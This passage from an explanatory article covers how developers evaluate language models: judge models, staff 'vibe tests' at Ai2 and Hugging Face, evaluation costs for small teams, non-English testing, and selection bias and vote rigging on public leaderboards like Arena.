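An open-weight judge would probably have given similar results. When JudgeArena used Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Olmo 3 7B Think won 54% of AlpacaEval comparisons, Olmo 3 7B won 44% and Apertus 8B won 9%. Ai2 used GPT-4.1 as the judge, corrected for length, and scored the corresponding models 52.1, 40.9 and 8.1. Three models are too few to prove that the judges are interchangeable, and Gemma 4 is newer than Olmo 3. But a developer choosing today could use an open-weight judge for the main result and occasionally run a commercial one for comparison.

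Ai2 used Qwen3 32B to score chat answers during Olmo 3's training, so it already had the software to run an open-weight judge. Qwen3 32B would have been a poor choice for the final test, though, because it had also written many of the training answers.

### What people check

Ai2's staff also tried out candidate models themselves, in what they call "vibe tests". After the first stage of chat training, they narrowed down the candidates by benchmark score, then asked each remaining one a series of questions before choosing. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they took two candidates into reinforcement learning, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They chose the released version by average score, answer length and another vibe test.

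Internal trials revealed problems that benchmark scores did not show. Ai2 trained Instruct models with answer limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the limit made little difference to the scores. But when staff used the models in an internal demonstration, the 7-billion-parameter model behaved badly after training with the longer limit, and the 32-billion-parameter model behaved badly after training with the shorter one. Ai2 therefore used the 8,000-token limit for the smaller model and the 16,000-token limit for the larger one.

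Hugging Face also tested SmolLM3 informally, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025). SmolLM3 can either reason at length or answer directly, and early chat versions failed badly at switching between the two within a conversation. The team built the IFThink dataset to teach this skill.

A vibe test takes little effort and can reveal faults nobody thought to measure. But staff who know what they hope to see are not neutral raters, and their impressions can't show how often ordinary users would prefer one model to another.

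### What smaller teams can afford

Ai2 had 1,024 H100 processors for Olmo 3 and estimates that the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model cost $2.75 million. Few teams can afford that, but testing a finished model costs far less. Gu and colleagues used about 400 hours on RTX A6000 processors to run OLMES on about 40 models, or roughly ten hours per model. The tests were mainly multiple-choice, so the models had to generate very little text.

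A team that fine-tunes an existing open-weight model can skip the pretraining trials. It can reuse published tests and extraction rules, and hold out two or three tests at no extra cost. Repeating every test on 14 models to measure noise would be harder to afford, but the team can get a rough estimate by running its own model three times. Reasoning models cost the most to test because their answers are long.

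### Languages other than English

Ai2 kept only English documents when it prepared Olmo 3's web data, and its main tests are also in English, so they don't measure how well a model serves people who write in other languages. For instance, on Ai2's version of AlpacaEval, the 70-billion-parameter model from the Swiss project Apertus scored 19.9 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 59.8, but these scores don't measure how well either model works in German or French.

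SmolLM3 supports six languages, according to Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* page, and the team added multilingual tests to its trials of multilingual data and to the main training run. Each added language adds work, because someone has to write or translate the questions, and extraction rules that look for "the answer is" have to recognize the equivalent phrase. Staff can also try out a model only in languages they read.

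Bits per byte works for comparing two models on the same text, but not for comparing a model's ability in two languages. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Greek or Russian letter takes two. A model that predicts Russian and English letters equally well will therefore get about half as many bits per byte in Russian.

A judge model doesn't need an answer key, but developers have to check its accuracy in each language, as JudgeArena's developers did. A test in the right language may also be too hard to be informative. In JudgeArena's Polish comparisons, six of the eight models won no more than 3% of the time.

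### Public arenas and large companies

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gives developers human votes they would otherwise have to pay for. It became an independent company in April 2025, and investors valued it at about $1.7 billion in January 2026. It depends on companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to supply the models it ranks.

Developers can also use the site to test unreleased models. OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the name "summit", and the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested prototypes months before its R1 model became widely known in the West. Small developers would benefit too, but a company with many prototypes has more to gain.

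Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each one's rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, by chance. If the company releases that version and reports that rating, it will have an unfair lead over a developer who tested only one. Collecting new votes on the released version removes this advantage, for the same reason that developers keep some tests out of development.

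Even with fresh votes, a company can learn from earlier votes which style visitors like and train its next model to match. A few hundred rigged votes can also change the rankings.
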